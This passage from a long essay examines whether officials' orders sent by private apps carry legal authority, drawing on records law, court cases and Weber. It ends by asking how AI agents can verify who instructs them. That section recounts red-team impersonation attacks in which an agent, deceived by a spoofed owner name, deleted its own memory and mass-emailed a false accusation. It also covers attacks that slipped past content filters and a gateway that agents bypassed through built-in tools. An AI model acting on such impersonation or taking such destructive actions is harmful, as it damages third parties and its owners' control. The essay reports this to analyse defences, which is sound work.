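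Britain's information commissioner took the same view in 2012 of an email that Michael Gove, then education secretary, had sent from a private account known as "Mrs Blurt". The email was about government business, so the public could request it. In July 2023 the High Court in London ruled that the Covid inquiry could demand Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages. The government had objected that many were irrelevant, but the judges held that the inquiry was entitled to see them and judge their relevance itself. About 5,000 messages from the early months of the pandemic were missing from Johnson's phone, and he said he did not know why.

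The EU case concerned text messages, regardless of who owned the phone. The New York Times had asked the European Commission for messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, from the period when the EU was buying Covid vaccines. The Commission replied that it had none. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled that reply because the newspaper had produced credible evidence that the texts had existed, while the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find them. The Commission had not made clear whether someone had deleted the texts, whether they had been deleted automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. The court did not find that she had hidden anything. Its ruling could not recover the texts, but it made it harder for a public body to say it has no records without searching properly.

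Other governments have the same problem. The Australian information commissioner published a report on messaging apps in government agencies in March 2025 and raised concerns about disappearing messages in particular, according to Mondaq's *Messaging apps and information management lessons for government agencies*.

### Who can enforce the rule

Breaking the 20-day rule can lead to discipline, but only if the "appropriate supervisor" finds that the official broke it intentionally. For a cabinet secretary, that supervisor is the president. Separate criminal laws punish the unlawful destruction or concealment of federal records with fines or prison, but prosecutors normally have to show that the official acted willfully.

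Members of the public can do little about a missing record. In 1980 the US Supreme Court considered notes of Henry Kissinger's phone calls as secretary of state, which he had moved to the Library of Congress. It held that requesters cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to make an agency retrieve records it no longer holds, and that the records laws give them no right to sue for the records' return. The government has to recover the records, through the head of the agency, the national archivist and the attorney general.

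The Yemen chat showed the limits of this arrangement. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth*, a watchdog group sued the agency heads who had been in the chat, fearing that their messages would be deleted automatically. It also sued Marco Rubio as acting archivist, the official who was supposed to act when agencies lost records. Rubio was also secretary of state and a member of the chat. In June 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to ask the attorney general for help with any messages still at risk of deletion, but he saw little prospect of recovering those already deleted.

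British campaigners have had even less success. In 2022 the High Court dismissed their challenge to ministers' use of WhatsApp and private email, ruling that the public could not go to court to enforce the government's internal policies on the subject.

Inspectors general can investigate and recommend changes, but agencies may leave them undone. The seven earlier Pentagon reports contained 48 recommendations, of which 22 were still open in September 2025. They included removing unauthorized apps from the department's phones and training staff to use those phones properly. The inspector general added new recommendations in December. The acting chief information officer agreed, at least in part, to provide better tools, train senior leaders and clarify who may approve exceptions. He refused to cover the risks of outside messaging in the annual cybersecurity course because, he said, another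 required course already dealt with leaks through such apps. The inspector general replied that the existing training was evidently insufficient, since people were still breaking the rules.

### Texts at the White House

A separate rule in section 2209 of the same title of the U.S. Code applies the 20-day deadline to the president, the vice president, and their immediate staff and advisers. Its disciplinary provision covers only the staff and advisers, presumably because a president has no supervisor.

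On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the entire Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional. It argued that Congress had no power to regulate a president's papers and was intruding on the presidency. The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

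The next day David Warrington, the White House counsel, told staff in a memo to keep preserving work material anyway and to use official email for all work communications. He said they should save text messages only if the texts were the only record of a decision or action, or contained information not available elsewhere. He also exempted texts about matters that a staff member considered "ministerial", according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). CREW, a watchdog group, was one of the organizations that sued over the change.

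Warrington's approach has a practical advantage, because one clear email about a decision is probably more useful to future historians than 40 texts about it. But it lets the aide decide which texts matter, and the aide may not know at the time. Even an accurate summary would leave out who objected and what they said.

On May 20, 2026, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the White House in *American Historical Association v. Trump*. He found that the Presidential Records Act was probably constitutional, because Congress can make presidential records federal property and then regulate them. He also found a substantial risk that the White House was not fully complying with the act, including for electronic records created on personal devices. His preliminary order took effect on May 26. It applies to senior aides such as Susie Wiles and Stephen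 Miller but not to Trump or Vice President JD Vance, CBS News reported.

The government appealed. At a hearing on October 16, the appeals judges pressed its lawyer to say where the president's authority over his own work documents would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

### Raskin's letters

On November 19, 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to the heads of the FBI, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Bureau of Prisons. He told them to preserve messages on outside apps and investigate whether anyone had improperly deleted official records.

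In the letter to the FBI published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Raskin alleged "widespread destruction, mutilation, and concealment of government records" by Trump administration officials, seemingly to get around the law. As an example, he attached a Signal chat between Samuel Ramer, the FBI's general counsel, and Drew Lynch, an associate of Donald Trump Jr. Raskin wrote that they discussed a potential or ongoing investigation involving a person wanted on health care fraud charges, that the chat was set to delete messages after a week, and that Ramer appeared to have committed a felony.

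These are allegations, and one chat cannot establish a widespread practice. If Raskin has described it correctly, Ramer used an outside app to discuss what looks like FBI business, and the discussion would be hard to describe as scheduling. But the law allows him to use such an app if he saves a copy in time. Raskin did not say in the letter whether Ramer had forwarded the messages to an official account. The committee obtained the chat, but the FBI may not have a copy in its files.

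The Justice Department responded on November 20 that it "follows all legal requirements for the management of federal records", according to *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The quoted statement did not address Ramer's chat. The other agencies did not immediately comment.

Raskin gave the FBI until 5 p.m. on December 3 to certify that it was complying with the law. No reply seems to be public yet. As a member of the minority, he could not issue a subpoena by himself, but he is due to become the committee's chairman when Democrats take over the House in January. He could then demand the records that would show whether Ramer had saved a copy.

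## Whether authority belongs to the person or the office

If the highway official never saves her text telling the engineer to have the east lane reopened, she breaks the 20-day rule. But a rule about saving messages does not settle whether the text was an order, which the engineer needs to know before Thursday.

The holder view is that whoever lawfully holds a post has its powers everywhere, so a genuine order counts however she sends it. The office view is that the powers belong to the post, and its holder can use them only through the post's procedures.

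### The argument from one person in charge

American defenders of broad presidential control supply the best argument for the holder view. They won a large victory on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, at will. Trump had fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

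Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president. The president cannot run the government alone, so he needs officers, whom Alexander Hamilton called his "assistants or deputies". If they could use his power against his wishes, he would hold it in name only, and voters would not know whom to blame. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to remove them.

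The reasoning in that case extends fairly easily to phones, though nobody there was arguing about them. A deputy who ignores the president's clear wish because it came by text is also using the president's power against his wishes, at least until the paperwork arrives. Hamilton wanted an executive who could act with "secrecy" and "dispatch", and requiring every order to go through the proper system reduces both.

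Executive-branch lawyers have said for decades that the form of a president's instruction hardly matters. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) found no legal difference between an executive order and a directive called something else. Its author, Randolph Moss, cited a 1945 opinion that an informal letter from President Roosevelt stating a policy on strategic materials had the force of law.

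### "I want him home for Christmas"

Spoken orders can be valid too. Hegseth confirmed the Yemen mission with Central Command in a call, and an army could hardly fight if every order had to be in writing. The Fourth Circuit's *Rosemond v. Hudgins* (2024) is a useful test, because a prisoner's freedom depended on what a president had said on the phone.

James Rosemond was serving several life sentences for crimes connected with drug trafficking and a murder when Jim Brown, a retired football star, and his wife Monique asked Trump to release him. The Browns swore that Trump told them in a call on December 18, 2020, "I want to do this" and "I'm gonna do it", and that they then heard him tell people in the room, "I want this done. I want him home for Christmas." Trump left office a month later without signing anything for Rosemond, who asked a court to free him based on the call.

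The trial judge ruled that clemency had to be in writing, but the appeals court disagreed. Judge Steven Agee found no such requirement in the Constitution or in the English practice behind it, and wrote that a president could pardon someone by announcing it at a press conference in the Rose Garden. Gerald Ford's on-camera statement in 1974 that he had pardoned Richard Nixon would have been enough even if he had never signed the document.

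Rosemond still lost. Even on the Browns' account, Trump had said only what he wanted and was going to do, whereas Ford had said "I have granted". The Browns believed Trump had commuted the sentence, but their belief had no legal force because they had no power to commute it. Agee also pointed out that nobody could tell what sort of commutation Trump had in mind, since a man released from prison may still have to pay restitution or live under supervision. Between the call and the end of his term, Trump signed clemency warrants for 193 people, which suggested, though it did not prove, that he knew how to grant clemency formally when he intended to.

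The ruling strongly supports the holder view on clemency, but clemency is an unusual power. The Constitution gives it to the president alone and prescribes no procedure, whereas most officials get their powers from statutes, which may specify how to use them.

Even the Justice Department's lawyers do not treat a president's wishes as orders merely because they are his. Lyndon Johnson left a four-page memo to agency heads on the use of lie detectors, but it was undated, he had never issued it, and nobody at the time had understood it to have legal effect. The Justice Department's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concluded that it was not binding. Moss's 2000 opinion is also awkward for the holder view. He explained that a directive stays in force after its author leaves because it comes from "the Office of the Chief Executive", whereas if the power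 simply belonged to the man, his directives might be expected to lapse when he left.

The argument is also weaker below the presidency, because the Constitution does not give executive power to an agriculture secretary or a city manager. Three justices rejected it even for the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress may limit the grounds for removing the heads of such commissions, Ballotpedia reported. FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes her accusing the majority of fitting the government to a "theory of unitary, total executive control". Roberts himself left room for exceptions such as the Federal Reserve.

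### Weber's bureau

The classic account of the office view comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief out of personal loyalty, and under charismatic authority, they obey a leader they think exceptional. Under legal authority, they owe obedience to impersonal rules. They obey an official only because the rules empower her, and "only within the scope of authority of the office".

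Weber wrote that a modern administration separates the office from the household, "business from private correspondence", and public money and equipment from the official's own property (reprinted in Hurst, 2019, *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*). It also works from written files, which it keeps. Clinton's use of her own server went against most of these practices.

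Weber contrasted this with rulers who acted through "personal trustees, companions, or court-servants". They had no fixed powers, only whatever task the ruler had given them that day. He thought this arrangement was historically normal and permanent public offices were the exception.

Two of Weber's points apply to the agriculture minister who texted the ministry's system to hold one farm's payment. Weber wrote that a higher office may not normally take over the business of a lower one, such as a paying agency that decides on individual grants. Defenders of presidential control would object, at least when the higher office is the president's, because they want every officer to answer to him. Weber also thought that a modern office governs by general rules, while personal rulers hand out privileges and favors case by case. By that measure, the minister's text is odd more because it names one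 farm than because it came from a private phone.

Weber's account cannot show that an order from a private phone is invalid, because validity depends on the law. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article, explains that he meant the account as an ideal type, a simplified model to compare real organizations with, not a description of them or advice on how to run one.

### The wheat farmers of Bonneville County

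The best-known American rule on officials who exceed their powers comes from the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945 some farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to a government-owned company for crop insurance. They told the local committee, which acted as the company's agent, that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land where they had already sown winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. The company's Denver office accepted the application in May, and in July a drought destroyed most of the wheat.

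The company then refused to pay. Its regulations, published in the Federal Register that February, excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter wheat acreage. The farmers had not known this, and apparently neither had the committee. An Idaho jury awarded them the loss on all 460 acres, but the Supreme Court reversed the award, five to four.

Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee and that a private insurer would probably have had to pay. But he wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, even if the agent does not know it. Under this rule, an agent binds the government only when he has actual authority.

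Justice Robert Jackson thought this absurd. He wrote that a farmer who read the Federal Register closely enough to protect himself "would never get time to plant any crops". Jackson answered the old saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government by saying there was "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street." He had a point about fairness, but Frankfurter worried that, without the rule, a careless local agent could commit public money that Congress had never agreed to spend.

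The committee had used the official channel, since the farmers applied to the right body through its agent and on its form, and its branch office accepted. Using the official channel therefore cannot give an official a power that the law has withheld. *Merrill* does not settle whether using a private channel takes away a power that the official does have.

Both sides can accept *Merrill*. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes that a president's directive, whatever its form, has legal effect only if one of his powers supports it, and a defender of the holder view can agree. The two sides disagree about what happens when someone breaks a rule about how to give an order. If the rule is part of the power itself, no order has been given. If it is only a duty on whoever holds the power, the order stands and the holder is answerable for the breach.

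### What happens when someone breaks the rule

Legal rules about form come in both varieties, and there is also a third, which concerns only proof.

When someone breaks a validity rule, the resulting act is void. The Vacancies Act contains such a rule, limiting who may temporarily fill certain senior US posts and for how long. If someone serves outside those limits, what she does in performing the functions of the post has "no force or effect" under the U.S. Code, and nobody may ratify it later. Suppose an acting agency head signs a mining permit a week after her time has run out, using her official account and the correct form. A neighbor harmed by the mine could sue to have the permit thrown out, and the agency head's successor could not save it by approving it. Such lawsuits are the main way of enforcing the Vacancies Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

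The 20-day rule appears to be a conduct rule, which penalizes the person but leaves the act valid. Under the U.S. Code, the penalty is discipline for an intentional breach, although the rule's "may not" sounds absolute. Congress has used the phrase "no force or effect" elsewhere but did not use it here.

A rule or custom about proof helps other people know what the official did. A clemency warrant, for example, is evidence of a pardon that exists without it. In a 1929 memo quoted by the Fourth Circuit, the acting solicitor general, Alfred Wheat, called the method of recording a pardon "a mere detail" for the president to decide. The record was meant to guard against "spurious pardons".

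Most rules on channels seem to be conduct rules or proof rules, and there are practical reasons why they should be. If the 20-day rule decided whether the highway official's order was valid, the engineer could reopen the lane on Thursday and find out more than two weeks later that the order was void. A validity rule would also let a minister approve a grant by WhatsApp and, after the farmer had spent the money, declare the approval void because she had used the wrong app. The loss would fall on someone who had broken no rule, as it did in Idaho.

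Records law supports the same conclusion, since the rulings on John Holdren's and Michael Gove's private email treated work done on a private account as government work. It would be odd to require officials to preserve decisions they made on private accounts if those decisions had no effect.

There are probably exceptions. If a statute requires a signature, a published notice or a hearing before a decision takes effect, a text message is not enough. The Second Circuit said even a president must follow declassification procedures, and some of those may also determine whether a decision is valid.

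A valid order is not always safe to act on, so for the person who has to carry it out, a rule about how orders are proved can matter as much as a rule about what makes them valid. Suppose a prison warden gets a call from someone who says that the president has just commuted an inmate's sentence. Even if the commutation is valid, the warden should keep the inmate in his cell until he has seen the warrant or confirmed the order with the White House. Waiting may wrongly keep the inmate in prison for another night, which is a real loss, but acting on a prank call could release a murderer.

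### The two views and the cases

Clinton's private email fits the holder view, that authority belongs to the person, better, since her staff acted on her messages for four years and the inspector general faulted how she kept them without treating her decisions as void. Hegseth's Signal message can be explained only by using both views, because at Fort McNair he still had his authority over secrets and was still banned from using his own phone. Stephen Miller's "green light" was not an order on either view, because he had no power over the strikes. Trump's tweets about transgender troops would have changed the policy at once on a strong version of the holder view, but General Dunford waited for a direction through the defense secretary. The tweet declaring "total Declassification" is harder for that view to explain, because it was genuine, public and emphatic, yet the president's chief of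 staff swore that it was not an order. Hegseth's post forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic exceeded his powers on either view, whatever account he used.

Treating a genuine order as usually valid even when it is sent through the wrong channel is more defensible than placing authority strictly in the office or strictly in its holder. The official must have had the power to give the order, meant to use that power at that moment, and broken no rule that would make the order invalid. A recipient can rarely check all of that from a text message. If authority belonged strictly to the office, nothing done outside the proper system would count, which would have invalidated much of what Hillary Clinton did as secretary of state. Placing it strictly in the holder would turn every emphatic remark into a command.

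### Signs of personal rule

An official's use of a private channel is weak evidence that he was running a government department as a personal possession, though critics often treat it as proof. The Air Force staff in Romania who used their own phones had been left without proper equipment, and they were plainly working for the Air Force. Weber's court-servant differs from his civil servant in whom he thinks he is obeying and why, and we can infer little about either from the app he uses.

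Instructions to staff are more revealing. For example, the State Department director reportedly told his staff that their unit's mission was to support the secretary and that they should never speak of Clinton's email system again. The remark about the mission is ambiguous, because "the secretary" can mean either the office or Clinton herself, and supporting the office was the unit's job. The order never to mention the system is harder to explain innocently, since a unit that serves an office has no obvious reason to stop its staff from asking whether the office is following the law. The director disputed his staff's account. Even if it is accurate, the inspector general's report doesn't show that Clinton told him to say these things, so the remarks are better evidence of how he saw his job than of how she saw hers.

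It also matters whom the official is hiding from. David Morens, the health official who used Gmail because people kept requesting his government emails, seems to have been hiding from the public. That is bad, but he was not asking anyone to obey him instead of his agency. Staff who keep a channel secret from their department's own lawyers and security officers come closer to putting the person above the office.

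Who pays an official can also be a sign of whether authority belongs to the person or the office. The Clinton family paid Bryan Pagliano to maintain its private email server while he worked for the State Department. This is the sort of mixing of household and bureau that Weber had in mind, though Pagliano had no say in policy.

### Abuse on official paper

Defenders of the holder view can fairly reply that official procedure can also be abused. The minister who wants to punish a farmer can send the order from her ministry account, with a reference number and a copy to the legal team, and it would pass every check on the channel.

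The framers who wanted a single president made a similar complaint about councils. In the debates that the Supreme Court quoted in *Slaughter*, James Wilson said that having more than one person in charge "oftener serves to cover, than prevent malpractices", and Charles Pinckney warned that a president with a weak council would "shelter himself under their sanction". Likewise, when six people initial a memo, each may assume that another has checked it, and afterward nobody is clearly to blame.

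After she lost, Slaughter said the ruling lets presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager. Whether or not she is right about how presidents will behave, a president could do this openly, without using a private phone. He could dismiss the watchdog by official letter, name a replacement in the ordinary way, and leave a complete record of both.

The record is still worth having. Weber noted that a hierarchy of offices gives people a regulated way to appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. An appeal is much easier when the decision is in writing. A document can also reveal an abuse of procedure, as the date on Emil Michael's Anthropic memo did for Judge Lin.

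## How an AI agent can tell who is instructing it, and in what role

The agriculture ministry's grants system has not yet acted on the minister's Friday-night text about the farm payment. Before treating the text as an order from the minister, the system would need to check which account sent it, who controls that account, what office that person now holds, whether the office covers the action, and whether they are acting in that office. Software can do the first check almost perfectly. The later checks depend increasingly on staff records, legal interpretation, and the sender's intent.

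### Display names and fixed IDs

On most chat services, a message carries a display name, which the sender can change at any time, and an identifier such as a user ID or phone number, which is much harder to change. An agent can therefore tell reliably whether a message came from a known account by comparing the identifier with one on file, but not by checking the name.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that did both. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to misuse six live agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Each agent had a human owner who controlled its settings. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

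One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for private information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher, still using the false name, opened a new private channel. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there, and it mistook the researcher for Chris. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, its settings and its records of dealings with people. The researcher could also rename Ash and give someone else administrative access.

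After the two weeks ended, another researcher posed as Chris in the same way, told Ash that a named person was planning to harm people, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes participants were asking what was going on. It also tried to post the accusation on a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. A ministry's agent that made the same mistake could use a government address to send every grant applicant a false accusation about a farmer.

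Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has the ID in every channel. This would probably have stopped both impersonations. But the ID works only on Discord, so an agent that also takes emails and texts needs a trusted identifier for each service.

The researchers were looking for failures, and a single successful attack was enough to prove a weakness, so their results do not show how often impostors fool agents. Some of their other attacks failed. Both impersonations targeted Ash by posing as its owner, and Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, so they are not evidence about Claude. Newer versions of both models have since come out.

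### A familiar voice or number

The minister's number matches the one in the staff directory, which gives the grants system a stronger identifier than a display name. But the match shows only which number the text came from, and somebody else may be using that number.

In January 2024 a thief persuaded a phone company to move a number to a new phone. The number was linked to the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. His accomplices used the number to reset the account's password and announced that the agency had approved a new kind of bitcoin fund. The price of bitcoin jumped before the agency's chairman disowned the post. Any system that checked only the account or its phone number would have matched the post to the agency.

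Impostors can often fool people without using the real person's phone number. In late May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and texts to senators, governors and business executives. Some heard a voice like hers, which officials thought was AI-generated. The calls did not come from her number, but some recipients took them seriously at first. The impostor asked one lawmaker for a list of people the president might pardon. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which might explain how the impostor knew whom to call.

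In mid-June someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post, the impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them, using an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. The account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Signal lets users choose any display name, so the official-looking address was no better evidence of identity than the name "Chris" had been on Discord. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

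Neither case involved an AI agent, and neither impostor had taken over a real number. But they show that a voice is now poor evidence of identity, even for people who know the official. According to the Journal, the false Wiles gave herself away partly by asking questions about Donald Trump that the real Wiles could have answered. In one case she also asked for a cash transfer. To notice this, her targets needed to know what Wiles knew and how she normally behaved. An agent could compare a new message with an official's past ones, but a thief who has copied the official's phone can read those too.

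To check who is behind an account, software needs something that an impostor is unlikely to have, such as a secret key stored on a device the ministry issued. Even then, the check shows only that somebody has the device and can unlock it, and that person may be a member of the minister's family.

### Who holds the office tonight

Suppose the prime minister dismisses the agriculture minister at 6:00 on Friday evening, but the personnel office won't update the directory until Monday. At 9:40 that night, the dismissed minister texts the AI agent an instruction from her own phone. The message is from her, but she no longer holds the office that the directory lists.

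Software can do this check easily if somebody keeps the register up to date. Within one organization, the tools for keeping it current already work well. South points out that companies can use single sign-on, which gives each person one login for all the organization's systems, and can add or withdraw access centrally. If the ministry switched off the minister's account at six, every system that relied on it would reject her login from then on. But her personal number would stay in the directory, and in any agent's list of trusted contacts, until someone remembered to remove it.

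Ordinary staff directories also tend to record people and their job titles, but the agent needs information about offices, such as who is covering for a deputy director on leave and when an acting appointment ends. It may also need to tell which of a person's offices an instruction comes from. In 2025 Rubio was both secretary of state and acting archivist, so an agent could have authenticated a message from him and still been unable to tell which agency was giving the order.

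### Whether the office covers the action

Some limits on an office are easy to write into software. If a signed delegation allows the deputy director to approve grants of up to $50,000 until the end of March, a computer can check the amount and the date against it more reliably than a tired official can.

The agriculture minister's powers may be harder to encode. A statute might let her give the paying agency "general directions" but leave individual grants to the agency. Holding one farm's payment looks like an individual decision, but her lawyers might reply that she is directing the agency to hold all payments under review, and that this is the only one. The system will apply whichever reading the ministry entered, even if that reading is wrong. Somebody with legal training has to make that judgment before the text arrives, or the agent has to pass the question to a person who can.

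Orders also reach an agent through other people. The minister may tell her private secretary to have the payment held, the secretary may tell the grants agent, and the grants agent may ask a second agent to write to the farmer. Each should receive no more power than the one before. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on standards, products and regulation, and found that the technology for authenticating software is fairly mature. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app act on a user's account without having the password, handles a single step of delegation well. But none of the standards examined could trace authority through a longer chain.

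Without one, the second agent sees only a request from the first. It cannot tell whether the minister ordered the hold or the secretary assumed she would want it.

### Whether she is writing as minister

None of the earlier checks shows whether the minister is writing in her official role or as the sister of the man who owns the land next door.

A language model could probably catch the obvious cases. A request to bring forward her father's operation is clearly personal, and one that mentions the party's campaign is at least suspicious. But her text about the farm reads like ordinary ministry business whether she has found evidence of fraud or wants to help her brother buy the farm cheaply. American judges face a similar question about officials' Facebook posts, but they don't have to work out anyone's private motives.

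The ministry could make the check easier with an order form that requires her to name the office she is acting for, the power she is using and the reason. She could lie on the form, so it would not prove her purpose. But it would stop a private complaint in a chat from being mistaken for an order, and it would give the farmer's lawyer a specific claim to test on appeal.

### What developers tell their models

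Before any of these checks, the agent has to decide whether a piece of text is an instruction or just something to read. The companies that make the underlying models have written rules for this.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level rules and messages, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and those of the user. Below them are default guidelines that users can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. If the grants agent opens an email with a mail tool and finds the words "hold this payment", it should not follow them unless it has a higher-level instruction to act on such emails.

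OpenAI loosened this slightly in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, models may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a grants officer who asks the agent to fill in a form presumably also wants it to follow the form's instructions about attaching a map. The notes on the next two updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, list no change to these levels.

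A ministry could lose much of this protection without noticing. The application, not the model, labels each message as coming from a developer, a user or a tool, and OpenAI describes the user label as partly "a catch-all for data". If the ministry's software labels every incoming text as a user message, a text from anyone who has found the number has the same user authority as one from the minister.

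The levels also don't rank one user above another. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally takes precedence. If the minister and the head of the grants team both count as users and disagree about the farm, the agent should follow whoever wrote last, unless the ministry has given it a better rule.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same position. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Anthropic's model Claude should treat them as information and decide what to do based on its principals' wishes. But the document also covers an agent with several users, which is closer to how a ministry works. An organization can tell Claude that one user is in charge of design and another of resources, and Claude should then follow each user's instructions on their own subject.

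They also cover second-hand approvals. If another AI agent passes on an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that approval was given. The same reasoning would have applied to Stephen Miller's message in the Yemen chat that the president had given a "green light".

Both companies leave it to the organization to say who its officials are and what each of them may decide. An agent can follow either set of rules perfectly and still obey the dismissed minister, if the ministry has listed her number as belonging to a trusted user. The rules also describe how the developers want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

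### Fifteen models and eight attacks

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested how models behave when someone without authority asks for something dangerous. The paper also presents his own product, so he had an interest in showing that models need outside help.

Kodathala adapted eight attacks from the Agents of Chaos study and ran each one five times on 15 models. A model passed an attack only if it didn't attempt the dangerous action in any of the five runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed all eight, and Kimi K2.6 passed five. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, passed four, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the older Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed three, or 38 percent. Qwen3 Max did worse, at 25 percent, but Kodathala could run only four of the attacks on it.

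These scores overstate how often the models would fail in a single encounter, because a model failed an attack if it slipped at least once in five tries. A model with a one-in-five chance of making the dangerous move on each try would fail an attack about two times in three. There were also only eight attacks, so each one counts for more than 12 percentage points, and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 differ by a single attack. The test is better evidence that models differ widely than of how often any one of them would obey an impostor.

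Kodathala separately rebuilt the 11 original case studies and tested six models on them. One model made the dangerous call when a false owner asked for it. This is encouraging compared with what happened to Ash, but six models and one reconstructed scene are limited evidence.

Kodathala also ran the eight attacks through a harmful-text filter, which flagged only four. The rest read like normal requests. They were dangerous because of who was asking, which a filter that checks only the words cannot detect. The minister's text would presumably pass too, since grants staff write "hold tomorrow's payment" all the time.

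### Taking the decision away from the model

Kodathala's remedy is a gateway, a separate program that must approve each action before it happens. The agent cannot read or change the gateway's rules. Each user has a secret key. The user's software combines it with the message, the user's identity, the session, the time and a single-use random number to produce a short code that someone without the key cannot feasibly forge.

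Such a gateway at the ministry would reject the minister's text if the code did not match, the text was more than five minutes old, or the random number had already been used. An eavesdropper who copied Friday's message could therefore not resend it on Saturday. Once the gateway accepted the message, it would look up whether a minister may hold payments, regardless of any claim in the text that the prime minister had approved everything.

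With the gateway on, no model completed any of the dangerous actions in the main test. Kodathala admits that this result was almost guaranteed, because the test identified the caller to the gateway as someone other than the owner, and the gateway's rules reserved those actions for owners. The gateway also controls only the actions that pass through it. In trials with two agent products whose built-in tools were still on, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway.

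In a simulated banking test, the gateway blocked seven payments and other actions that attackers wanted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the models completed from 100 to 80 percent. The protection came from a list of approved payees. Checking the user's identity did not help, because the hostile instructions were in material that the real user had asked the agent to read. Similarly, if the minister forwards the grants agent a letter containing a hidden command, checking her signature on the message will not reveal the command, because the signature is genuine.

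The gateway holds a copy of each user's key, so whoever runs it could in principle forge a minister's orders. That would matter to an auditor investigating the ministry, though it might not worry a company. A public-key signature avoids the problem because only the minister holds the signing key, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

### Approving one exact action

A signature on a vague message proves little about what the signer agreed to. Clinton's email telling an aide to "turn into nonpaper" and send it would have been just as ambiguous if she had signed it.

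Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a way to tie approval to one exact action. They run ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment technology, and the paper is a design for payments, without test results. The process works roughly like this:

1. The organization keeps a dated record of who may act, for what purpose and up to what limit.
2. Software writes out the proposed payment in a fixed format, including the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount and the expiry time. It then computes a digest, a short code that changes if any of these details change.
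3. The system checks the payment against the record and current rules, and sets aside the money so that nobody else can spend it.
4. If a person has to approve, she must have authority of her own for that payment. She sees the details and approves that digest.
5. The system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The payment system computes the digest again from the instruction it has actually received. If the two match, it uses up the credential and pays.

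In the paper's example, a finance director called Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets an agent pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice by itself. When it proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and a colleague both have to approve. Their approval covers only that payment and does not raise the agent's limit. If a fraudster changes the supplier's bank account after Jane has approved, the payment's digest changes and the approval no longer counts.

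The grants system could use the same method for the farm. The order would name the claim, the payment to hold, the date the hold ends, the minister's office and the power she is using. If she signed it, nobody could later extend it to the farmer's other claims or next month's payment. The signature would be just as valid if the order arrived over WhatsApp, since it depends on the key and the contents, not the app. If the statute leaves the decision to the paying agency, the system should refuse even a signed order, because in this design approval does not make up for missing authority.

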